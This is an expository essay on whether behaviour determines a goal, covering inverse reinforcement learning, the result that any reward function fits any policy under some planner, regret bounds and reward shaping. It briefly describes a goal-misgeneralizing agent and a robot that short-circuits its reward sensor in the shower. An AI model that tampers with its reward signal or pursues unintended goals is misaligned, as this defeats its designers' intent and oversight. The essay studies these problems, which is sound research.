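# Splitting a policy into a planner and a goal, and whether behaviour determines either

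## Policies, planners and reward functions

Economists, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence often explain behaviour by splitting it into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into action. The planner includes skill as well as bias, oversight and false belief. The policy is the complete behaviour that the goal and planner produce together. An observer cannot see the split directly. For example, a father who loses at chess to his daughter may have wanted to win and played badly, or he may have wanted her to win and played well. Since many combinations of goal and planner produce the same actions, it is unclear whether behaviour alone determines what goal a person or machine has, or how good they are at achieving it.

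People also explain animals and other systems this way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in doing so, and gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. An observer who describes the bear in those terms can make a reasonable guess about what it would do in a warmer climate.

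### The formal pieces

An environment consists of states (situations), the actions one can take in them, and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this an MDP/R, a Markov decision process (the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice) without its reward function. They leave the reward out because an observer wants to discover it but can inspect the rest.

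A policy, π, assigns an action to every state. Some writers let it assign probabilities over actions instead. A state may include the whole history so far, so the definition also covers people and machines with memory. (In economics, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn their readers, "policy" normally means a tax or a regulation. Here it always means a rule for choosing.)

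A reward function, R, gives a number to each state and action, and is the usual way to represent a goal formally. A utility function does the same for whole histories.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. The value of a policy at a state, V_R^π(s), is the total discounted reward that one can expect from following the policy from there on. The best achievable value, V*_R(s), obeys a rule known as the Bellman equation:

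V*_R(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V*_R(next state) ]

The best action in any state is the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted best achievable value of the next state. One can therefore solve a short problem by starting at the end and working backwards.

Regret is the gap between the best possible value and the value of the policy the agent follows: Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V_R^π(s).

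A planner, p, takes any reward function and returns a policy. A perfect planner always returns a policy with zero regret. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the same kind of function a "behavioural model". *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) defines irrationality as the planner's deviation from a perfectly rational one. Because a planner returns only one policy for each reward function, it must include a rule for breaking ties between equally good actions. It also returns a policy for every reward function, so it implies something about how the person being modelled would behave with goals they do not have, which nobody can check by watching them.

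A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair, or a decomposition, of π when

p(R) = π

that is, when the planner, applied to that reward function, returns exactly the observed policy. Among the compatible pairs there is presumably one that informed human judgement would accept as the person's real goal and real shortcomings. This is the intended pair. There is no formula for it, and Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a formula would probably amount to a solution of the whole problem.

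The description length K_L(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program in a programming language L that outputs x. It is the most general formal version of simplicity, so it is a natural candidate for choosing among planner-reward pairs that fit equally well. Description length depends on L. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages.

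### A snack or the office

A very small environment shows the difficulty. At the start, a person either takes a snack, which ends the episode, or goes to the office. At the office, they either collect their pay or leave, and either action ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. The observed policy is to take the snack at the start and to collect the pay at the office. A policy covers every state, so it includes what the person would do at the office even if they never go there on their own. Someone could learn that part of the policy by dropping them off there.

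We can read this person in two ways. Reading A gives them a perfect planner and a strong taste for snacks. Reading B gives them a strong desire for pay and a planner that maximises only the next reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the greedy planner and write it as p(R)(s) = argmax over a of R(s, a). Any reward not listed in the table is 0.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | perfect | next reward only |
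| Reward for the snack | 1 | 0.3 |
| Reward for collecting pay | 0.2 | 1 |
| Comparison at the start | snack 1, office 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | snack 0.3, office 0 |
| Comparison at the office | pay 0.2, leaving 0 | pay 1, leaving 0 |
| Resulting policy | snack; collect | snack; collect |
| Best value at the start | 1, from the snack | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, from the office |
| Regret at the start | 0 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

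Both readings satisfy p(R) = π. Under A, the person does what is best for them. Under B, they lose 0.6 each time they are at the start, because walking to the office gives no reward until the next step.

Now suppose that a helper can either leave the person alone or drive them to the office, and that the drive takes as long as the walk. A helper who accepts A leaves them alone, since the snack is worth 1 and the trip only 0.18. A helper who accepts B drives them, since the trip is worth 0.9 and the snack only 0.3. If the helper accepts B and A is the truth, the person loses 0.82. If the helper accepts A and B is the truth, the person forgoes 0.6. (These two losses are on separate scales and one cannot weigh them against each other. Halving every reward in either reading would halve the loss and leave every choice as it was.)

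Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where the person's own policy leads to high regret. By that definition, the drive to the office is an override under A. Under B, leaving the person alone leads to high regret. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the odd consequence that failing to make someone more rational can also count as an override, because their formalism has no neutral default. Whether the helper is interfering or neglecting their duty depends on which decomposition is right, and the policy is the same in both.

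Another candidate besides A and B is a person who has B's reward function and plans flawlessly, but wrongly believes that the road to the office is closed. They too take the snack at the start, and collect their pay if they somehow find themselves at the office. This person needs somebody to tell them that the road is open, rather than a driver.

### What the split is for

The policy is enough to tell us what this person will do tomorrow in the same two states. The reason to split it into a planner and a reward function is to answer questions that we can't answer from a list of actions.

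One of these is how to help someone do better than they do now. A machine that copies the policy takes the snack, and a more accurate copy takes it more reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning a reward function to imitating a policy when a system must outperform humans or transfer to new environments, or when people need to be able to interpret it. Economists estimate preferences for a similar reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data are little help in predicting the effects of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how economists first estimated what Danish car owners want, then computed how they would behave under other tax rates and how well off they would be. In the model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol would leave most citizens better off,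 raise revenue and cut emissions. The economists could not have supported the claim about who would be better off with a summary of past purchases that left out preferences.

A second use is predicting how a system will behave as its abilities grow. If the person in the example gained foresight but kept the same rewards, nothing would change under A, whereas under B they would start going to work. This difference can matter more with machines. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit a set of spheres in the right order, among obstacles, and that had a partner to follow. Its designers rewarded it only for visiting the spheres correctly. When the partner led it along a wrong path, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, while navigating the obstacles as skilfully as ever. The agent was competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, and more skill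 at following would not have helped it visit the spheres correctly.

The split also separates mistakes from preferences. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) considers agents that plan a few steps ahead, carry out the partial plan and then plan again. This is often a sensible way to save effort, but it also leads people to lock themselves out of the house without their keys. Hardly anyone would conclude that they wanted to be locked out. Reading B has the same structure, and it seems an ordinary description of a person.

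Common sense is much less help with an unfamiliar system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, move through grid mazes to a goal square. In one version they placed a key in a maze that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards it. One could explain this as a planning error or as a weak preference for keys; the researchers treat the key as a distractor. They also found that the model chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes grew larger and the walls denser, and they caution that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. They say there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

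### Three tests for a robust definition

Whether a policy "really" has a certain goal is a vague question, so it helps to set criteria for a good answer in advance. One can ask whether the policy robustly defines the goal, or the planner, and test for uniqueness, stability and usefulness.

Uniqueness means that the policy determines a single answer. Taken literally, this is too strict, because doubling every reward never changes a perfect planner's choices, and the difference shouldn't matter to anyone. Skalse and Abate use a weaker requirement. Two reward functions are indistinguishable under a behavioural model f when f(R₁) = f(R₂), and this ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the indistinguishable reward functions lead to the same result. For example, A and B are interchangeable for someone deciding whether to keep snacks in stock, but not for the helper with the car.

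*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* expresses the shortfall in terms of information, with the inequality H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The pair contains more information than the policy does. In the example, an observer who knows the policy for certain and thinks A and B equally likely has no uncertainty about π but one bit of uncertainty about the pair. Further observation can't remove that bit because, as Armstrong points out in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an observer who knows the policy perfectly has nothing more to learn from watching. The gap is generally much wider than one bit, because every reward function fits the policy under some planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

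Stability means that small changes do not overturn the answer. Several things might change, including the policy and the planner that the observer assumes. If the person skips the snack one morning in a hundred, an account of their goal should not flip from snacks to pay. Now suppose the observer takes the person to be a perfect planner with a discount factor of 0.9. The choice at the start then implies that the snack is worth more than 0.9 times the pay, which rules out B's rewards (0.3 for the snack and 1 for the pay). With a discount factor of 0.25, the same choice implies only that the snack is worth more than a quarter of the pay, so B's rewards are possible again. This change in the discount factor is large to keep the arithmetic simple, and it is harder to determine how small an error can be and still change the answer. Skalse and Abate treat the problem formally by considering an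 observer who assumes a behavioural model f when the behaviour really comes from another model, g. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), the observer would infer R₁ from someone whose reward function is R₂. Their central requirement is that, whenever this happens, R₁ and R₂ are close enough to count as equivalent.

The third thing to vary is the description language, which matters only if simplicity is used to choose between planner-reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can always construct a language in which the single character "0" encodes a chosen pair and every rival needs an enormous program. A preference for short descriptions is worth little if it depends on such a choice, so the ranking should hold across languages that people would consider reasonable, though nobody has settled which languages those are.

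An answer is useful if it gets new situations right, and some people would put this test first. A commenter under Armstrong's post argued that if nobody built an agent out of a planner and a reward function, then no decomposition of it is "true", and some are only useful. He added that measuring usefulness itself requires assumptions. That seems fair, though the test can still rule out pairs in the example. Suppose someone at the start offers the person a choice between the snack and the pay. Reading A predicts that the person takes the snack and reading B that they take the pay, so at least one of the pairs will be wrong. The trial would still leave more than one compatible pair, because a larger environment has a larger policy, with compatible pairs of its own.

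Knowing the goal may not be enough for this test either. Bellot and colleagues construct a medical system that chooses between two treatments and whose objective the observer knows exactly. They describe two sets of beliefs the system might hold about how treatment, blood pressure and the disease interact, both of which match everything observed under either treatment. For patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level, the first treatment is optimal under one set of beliefs and the second is optimal under the other. The observer cannot predict which treatment the system will choose, because its beliefs are part of the planner and the data do not determine them.

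## Why every reward function fits every policy

Readings A and B give the same person different goals, and both are plausible. The person's behaviour does not rule out any goal, even an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof appears in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor.

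For any policy π and any reward function R, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The definition of a planner allows this because it doesn't require a planner to use its input. Given R, p returns π, so R fits π when paired with p.

Suppose somebody claims that the person in the example wants only to leave the office without their pay. The reward function is then 1 for leaving and 0 for everything else. A planner that always returns "snack; collect" makes this claim consistent with the person's behaviour. So does a planner that plans perfectly for every other reward function but returns "snack; collect" for this one. Banning planners that ignore their input therefore doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion.

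The policy π restricts the planner a little more than it restricts the reward function, because it rules out any planner that never returns π. Armstrong told a reader that almost all planners can return every policy, so π rules out very few.

The theorem grew out of blog posts that Armstrong published in October 2017. They describe an agent, H, that repeatedly presses one of two buttons and switches to the other whenever an outside observer presses a third button, X. H may want to press its original button, in which case X acts like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the other button, in which case X frees it from annoying social obligations. Or X may change which button gives H pleasure, and H is rational throughout. Armstrong's readers had H's complete algorithm but could not tell from it which of these explanations was right.

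### The degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped twin

Armstrong and Mindermann also show how to build compatible planner-reward pairs mechanically from the policy. These degenerate pairs put all the content of the policy into either the planner or the reward function and leave almost nothing in the other.

The indifferent pair combines the planner that always returns π with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing and takes the snack as a kind of reflex.

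In the greedy pair, the reward function encodes the policy. The planner, from reading B, maximises only the next reward. The reward function, R_π, gives 1 for whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for anything else, so the person wants to do exactly what they do. At the start, choosing the snack gives 1 and choosing the office gives 0. At the office, collecting gives 1 and leaving gives 0.

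(A perfect planner would also work with R_π here, because the snack is worth 1 and the office only 0.9. It would fail if the office had a second payday, since 0.9 + 0.81 is more than 1. A reward function that gives 0 for following the policy and −1 for every departure from it avoids this problem in any environment.)

The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p produces for its negative: (−p)(R) = p(−R). The negative of the greedy planner picks the action with the lowest next reward. Combined with −R_π, it describes a person who always does what they hate most.

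The same trick works on any compatible pair, because

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So for every compatible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) fits the policy equally well. The table applies these results to the example. The planner and reward in each row produce the observed policy, and rewards not listed are 0. The last column gives the better choice for the helper with the car.

| Pair | Planner | Reward for the snack | Reward for collecting pay | Regret at the start | Better for the person |
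|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | always returns the observed policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | no difference |
| Greedy | highest next reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | leave alone |
| Anti-greedy | lowest next reward | −1 | −1 | 1 | drive |
| Twin of reading A | lowest discounted total | −1 | −0.2 | 1 | drive |
| Twin of reading B | lowest next reward | −0.3 | −1 | 0.3 | leave alone |

The twins seem to me the most troubling rows, because a twin keeps all the structure of the original. The twin of reading B has the same short-sightedness and the same ratio between the snack and the pay. But the helper should drive the person to the office under reading B and stay away under its twin, where the trip is worth −0.9 and the snack −0.3. If the intended pair is correct, a helper who accepts its twin will work against the person whenever the choice matters.

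### Counting the pairs

Counting the possible pairs of planner and reward function shows how little the observer learns about the reward function. The person has two possible actions at the start and two at the office, which gives four possible policies. Suppose the only candidate reward functions are those of readings A and B. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners and 16 × 2 = 32 pairs.

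The observer then sees "snack; collect". If the reward function is A's, the planner must assign that policy to A's rewards but can assign any of the four policies to B's, so four planners fit. Four also fit if the reward function is B's, so eight of the 32 pairs are compatible with the observed policy.

Suppose the observer treats all 16 planners as equally likely, whichever reward function the person has. The observed policy then has a probability of 4/16, or 1/4, under either reward function. An observer who was 70 per cent confident in A's rewards before seeing the policy is still 70 per cent confident afterwards.

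The observer does learn something about the planner, because nine of the 16 planners never return the observed policy and can be ruled out. The observer also learns how the planner and the reward function constrain each other. If the planner is perfect, for instance, the reward function must be A's. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same pattern in a study by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred the preferences of simulated agents walking among restaurants. Some of the study's conclusions were of the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it is naive about its own future behaviour". Evans and colleagues could infer more about preferences only because they considered just six planners, none of them anti-rational.

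More generally, with k policies and n reward functions there are kⁿ planners. For any given reward function, kⁿ⁻¹ of them, a fraction 1/k, return the observed policy. This fraction is the same for every reward function, so the count doesn't favour any of them. Planners can't be counted when there are infinitely many reward functions, but the conclusion holds for any prior (an initial assignment of probabilities) under which the observed policy is equally likely whatever the person wants.

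Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the role of the prior explicit:

P(R | π) ∝ P(π | R) × P(R)

The term P(π | R) is the total probability of all the planners that turn R into π. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it has no defined value until the observer assumes something about planners.

With a different assumption, the observer can learn a lot. If they give the perfect planner a probability of 1/2 and spread the other half evenly over all 16 planners, the observed policy has a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 under A's rewards and 1/8 under B's. An observer who began undecided then favours A by five to one.

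Suppose we replace the perfect planner with a self-denying one that always chooses the smaller of the two prizes. Given A's rewards, it walks to the office for the pay, and given B's, it takes the snack. The same observer, watching the same behaviour, now favours B by five to one. Most people would find the perfect planner more believable, but for reasons other than this person's policy.

### Why more observation does not help

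Observing more behaviour would not reduce the uncertainty here, because the observer is assumed to know the whole policy already. One reader suspected that the real difficulty came from being unable to observe a policy completely. Armstrong replied that assuming full knowledge of the policy makes the problem easier.

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two kinds of ambiguity that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh described in 2016. The first arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The second arises when an observer sees an agent in only some environments, and watching it in more environments can reduce this ambiguity. Both exist even when the observer knows the agent plans perfectly. An unknown planner adds a third kind, which may remain even after the observer has watched the agent in many environments.

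If the person takes the pay in the trial where somebody offers them a direct choice between it and the snack, they cannot be a perfect planner with A's rewards. But A's rewards fit again if the person plans perfectly except when somebody makes them an offer, and then takes the smaller prize out of politeness. The theorem applies to the policy that includes this trial just as it did to the original one.

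Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not solve the problem in general, even though the polite planner looks ad hoc and might be rejected as too complicated.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Having many compatible pairs matters because they do not all lead to similar advice. If reading B is right, the person's regret at the start is 0.6, but a helper who accepts the greedy pair sees no regret and does not intervene.

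Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a general bound on such losses for a related problem, in which a machine receives a reward signal that may be wrong. For example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the machine observes.

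Everitt and colleagues allow every possible true reward function, with values between 0 and 1, and every possible corruption function. In any world in this class, we can replace each true reward r with 1 − r and change the corruption function so that the robot still observes the same rewards. All its observations are then the same, so it behaves as before. But if its true reward over t steps was G, it is now t − G. A robot that does well in one of these worlds therefore does badly in the other, and it cannot tell which one it is in.

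Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have, a result called the half-maximal regret bound. The robot gains nothing by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend the bound to people. The observed policy replaces the observed reward, and the planner replaces the corruption function. They allow every reward function with values between −1 and 1 and let the helper act in a new environment with the same states and actions, though the actions may have different effects.

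Suppose the helper's policy has value v under some reward function R. Its value under −R is then −v. The two regrets are

V*_R − v  and  V*_−R + v

and their sum, V*_R + V*_−R, does not depend on v. Whatever the helper does, at least one of the regrets is half the sum or more. The sum is also the gap between the best and worst results obtainable under R. Choosing the R with the widest gap makes the sum equal to the largest regret that any policy could suffer, which gives the bound.

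For example, the observed policy has a regret of 0.6 under reading B and 0.3 under its twin, a total of 0.9. If the helper drives the person to the office every time, the regrets are 0 and 0.9. Driving them one time in four makes both regrets 0.45, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret.

This argument shows that no plan is safe against every reward function, and it does not use the observed policy. Theorem 1 shows that every reward function is compatible with that policy, so the helper cannot rule any out by watching the person. This makes the argument relevant to an observer.

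Armstrong and Mindermann presented the work in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A reviewer objected that the regret bound was not really new, because the planner plays the role of the corruption function, and considered the paper's argument about simplicity the main contribution. I think the reviewer was right about the bound, but it still holds for people.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a later theorem of the same kind, with regret measured as a proportion of the attainable value. The simplest example has two states and two reward functions, each favouring a different state. A policy judged on both reward functions can do no better than alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under each.

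All these bounds describe the worst case and ignore how likely it is. Suppose a helper gives reading B a probability of 99 per cent and its twin 1 per cent, and measures both on the same scale. Driving the person to the office then has an expected regret of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The worst case is still 0.9, but few people would base the decision on it. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. They take it as a reason to state precisely how the two are related.

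### How much follows

Theorem 1 depends on allowing any function to be a planner. It shows that an observer needs assumptions about planners, but it gives no reason to think all compatible pairs of planner and reward function are equally credible. Treating all planners as equally likely is a strong and strange assumption, because it implies that how a person pursues one goal is no guide to how they would pursue another. Most of us would expect someone who walks across town to collect their pay to do the same for a cake if they wanted it enough.

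A reader of a later repost of Armstrong's article argued that natural assumptions are plentiful, so needing some is not a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour. As an example, he said that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, although he could have stabbed himself. The sign-flipped version of any sensible account implies that he wanted to be stabbed, and the indifferent pair implies that he did not care. He thought these implications were reason enough to discard both.

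Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints eliminate many reward functions, including the ones in his article. But he doubted that the remaining ones would all be safe or reasonable, because there are so many candidates. He said that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not abandon it, and that nobody had yet specified the necessary assumptions in enough detail.

I think the reader is right to discard those pairs. But the sandwich is not evidence against them, because they predict it as well as any other compatible pair does. He discards them because he already holds an excellent assumption about planners, which is that people do not reliably do what they most hate.

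Two planner-reward pairs that are compatible with the same policy give the same action in every situation, so no later action can show that an observer chose the wrong pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption that separates such pairs a normative assumption. It differs from an assumption made in ordinary prediction, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, because people will find out if that one is wrong.

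This ambiguity doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to imitate the person, because every compatible pair of planner and reward function produces the same policy. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that researchers usually use inverse reinforcement learning for imitation, and that existing methods imitate well enough without any guarantee of finding the true reward function.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for researchers who need the reward function. They can assume a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, or they can learn the connection from examples of behaviour whose reward functions they already know. Schwarzer and colleagues take the second approach and require the new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples. This can work well, but somebody has to supply the reward functions for the examples, and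 nobody can tell from the policies alone whether those reward functions are correct.

A more radical objection is that some systems have no reward function to find. In a comment on Armstrong's original post, a reader asked about the preferences of a pen, which leaves marks on paper until somebody presses a button to retract the tip. The reader answered that the framework does not apply to pens or to the agent with the buttons, but only to something like a chess computer, which predicts the consequences of its moves and picks the one that scores best. One can describe anything else as maximising a reward, but only as one can describe any solar system as revolving around one of its planets, by adding enough epicycles.

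Armstrong replied that many human values resemble the agent with the buttons, because they shift in response to considerations that may or may not be relevant. The objection also doesn't help someone who can observe only behaviour, because the reader's condition concerns how a system produces its actions. The reader acknowledged that a system that meets the condition could behave exactly like one that doesn't.

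### The comparison with Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. In their version, the person's behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the person's reward function to the "ought". Deriving the reward function from the behaviour requires an assumption about how the "ought" influences the "is", and that assumption is the planner.

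The comparison holds for the logic of the problem. Actions alone never establish a goal, because a different goal, paired with a suitable planner, would always produce the same actions. Inferring the goal therefore requires a further premise, which cannot be derived from the actions either.

The comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is weaker as an account of what a reward function is. "She wants to win" is ordinarily a statement of fact about somebody's mind, and it may be true even if she ought to want something else. Hume's argument is about inferring an "ought" from facts, so it doesn't show that one fact can't be inferred from another. Other facts, such as how her brain produces her behaviour, might be evidence about what she wants, though Armstrong expects that using them would require further assumptions.

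The comparison works better for mistakes. Anyone who says the person in the example is wrong to take the snack is holding them to a standard, such as how much weight they should give to pay that arrives one step later, but their behaviour shows at most how much weight they do give it. Even an observer who knew that the person wanted the pay would need another premise to conclude that anybody ought to drive them to the office.

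## What one half reveals when the other is known

An observer who assumes correctly how the planner works can learn a great deal about the reward function, but usually cannot recover it exactly. An observer who knows the reward function faces a similar limit, because one policy shows only part of the planner.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) compare three problems in which two of the goal, the policy and the world model are known and the third is not. Planning looks for a policy, given the goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal, given the policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues start from the policy and the goal, and look for the world model that the policy contains.

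### Reward functions that share a best policy

Suppose an observer knows that the person in the snack example plans perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9. As before, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a less obvious change that also preserves the best policy, now called potential shaping. It starts with a potential, Φ, which is any function that gives a number to each state. Every move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward of

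γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These extras cancel along any path. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the terms in Φ(s₁) disappear. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the extras on the whole path add up to −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the person starts, so it can't change how policies rank.

Engineers use shaping to guide a learning system towards a distant reward by giving it extra rewards along the way. Extra rewards that do not come from a potential can backfire. For example, someone who earns a bonus for each step towards the office, and loses nothing for steps away from it, can keep collecting bonuses by pacing back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards of this kind. They also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, any change to the reward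 other than positive rescaling and potential shaping may alter the best policy.

The table applies a potential of 1 at the office, and 0 everywhere else, to the rewards of reading B.

| Action | Reward in reading B | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Take the snack | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Go to the office | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Collect pay | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Leave without pay | 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

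A perfect planner goes to the office under both the original and the shaped rewards, because the office is worth 0.9 and the snack 0.3, so for this planner the shaped rewards are another way of writing the same goal. The short-sighted planner in reading B took the snack under the original rewards, but it goes to the office under the shaped ones, because the next reward is now 0.9 for going and only 0.3 for the snack.

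A change in rewards can also alter the perfect planner's behaviour but not the short-sighted planner's. If we add 1 to reading A's rewards for both actions at the office, collecting pay gives 1.2 and leaving gives 1. The short-sighted planner behaves as before. For the perfect planner, the office is now worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, more than the snack, so it chooses the office instead. Whether two reward functions are equivalent therefore depends on the planner, and an observer who assumes the wrong planner will group them wrongly.

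(Adding one constant to every reward is harmless in an environment that never ends. In the snack example a large constant would favour the office, because that path contains two rewards and the snack only one.)

For a system that learns by trial and error, shaping can also look like a change in the planner. Such a system may store an estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is in each state, starting from initial guesses. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values are based on the potential makes the same updates throughout as one that receives the shaping rewards. For a broad class of ways of choosing actions, the two behave identically, so an observer cannot tell whether a learner receives extra rewards or started with different Q-values.

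### What mistakes add

A perfect planner's choices show which action is best, but not by how much. The choices of a planner that makes mistakes can reveal more if the observer knows how the mistakes arise. The standard example is the Boltzmann planner, which chooses better actions more often. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(v/λ), where v is the action's value and a larger λ means noisier choices.

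Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a version of this planner that maximises its rewards plus a bonus for varied choices. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its choices. Let V(s) be the best total of discounted rewards and bonuses that the planner can expect from state s, and let

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

be the value of taking action a there. The best policy is then

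π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ )

where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over the actions, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows π, λ and γ but not V, and V can be any function of the state. If we choose any number v(s) for each state and put it in place of V, the formula defines a reward function R. Substituting this R back into the expression for V(s) gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. Cao and colleagues prove that no other value function satisfies the equation, so this R produces π.

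Counting the unknowns explains the result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, and changing them amounts to potential shaping.

Suppose the person in the example takes the snack on 80 per cent of mornings and collects the pay on 90 per cent of visits to the office, with λ = 1. The pay must then be worth log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 more than leaving without it, whatever V is. Whether the pay is worth more than the snack depends on V. If V is 1 at the start and 0 at the office, the snack is worth 0.78 and the pay −0.11. If V is 0 at the start and 1 at the office, the snack is worth −0.22 and the pay 0.89.

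Knowing one reward in each state would be enough to determine the others. If walking to the office and leaving without pay are both worth 0, then V has to be 2.30 at the office and 3.68 at the start, which makes the snack worth 3.46 and the pay 2.20. But the person's choices do not determine those two zeros, so someone has to supply them.

The observer also has to know λ. Doubling both λ and all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so a person with strong desires and unsteady choices can behave exactly like one with weaker desires and steadier choices.

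| Change to the rewards | Perfect planner | Boltzmann planner, λ known | Next reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double all of them | same policy | choices become less noisy | same policy |
| Potential shaping | same policy | same policy | policy can change |
| Add a separate constant in each state | policy can change | policy can change | same policy |

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) extend this kind of comparison to many sources of evidence in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For a perfect planner in a single environment, they find that the reward function can vary much more than rescaling and shaping allow. It can give each state any value, as long as the best actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short of it, by any amount. A Boltzmann planner's policy narrows the reward function further because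 its error rates determine how far each action falls short.

The same holds when people compare two courses of events instead of acting. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with Boltzmann noise contain more information than comparisons without errors, because people confuse two options more often when their values are close. This result depends on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which people's actual mistakes rarely have.

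Their catalogue includes a further ambiguity for rewards that depend on what happens after an action. Suppose somebody buys lottery tickets that win one time in ten. They might value a win at 10 and a loss at 0, or enjoy playing and value either result at 1. A ticket is worth 1 on average in both cases, so they buy the same tickets. If the odds improve to one in two, the ticket is worth 5 in the first case and still 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave a learned reward function almost unconstrained wherever the probabilities have changed, even if it explained the original behaviour perfectly. The ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action, but then the reward for buying a ticket already reflects the old odds.

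### More environments and different degrees of patience

Watching an agent in more environments can remove some ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a procedure for doing this when the agent plans perfectly and its rewards depend only on the state. The procedure assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state.

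The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and switching to the other. One experiment can test many pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state. From each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent changes its choice gives the state's reward relative to the two extremes. Repeatedly halving the range of possible α locates this point, and for d states and an acceptable error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

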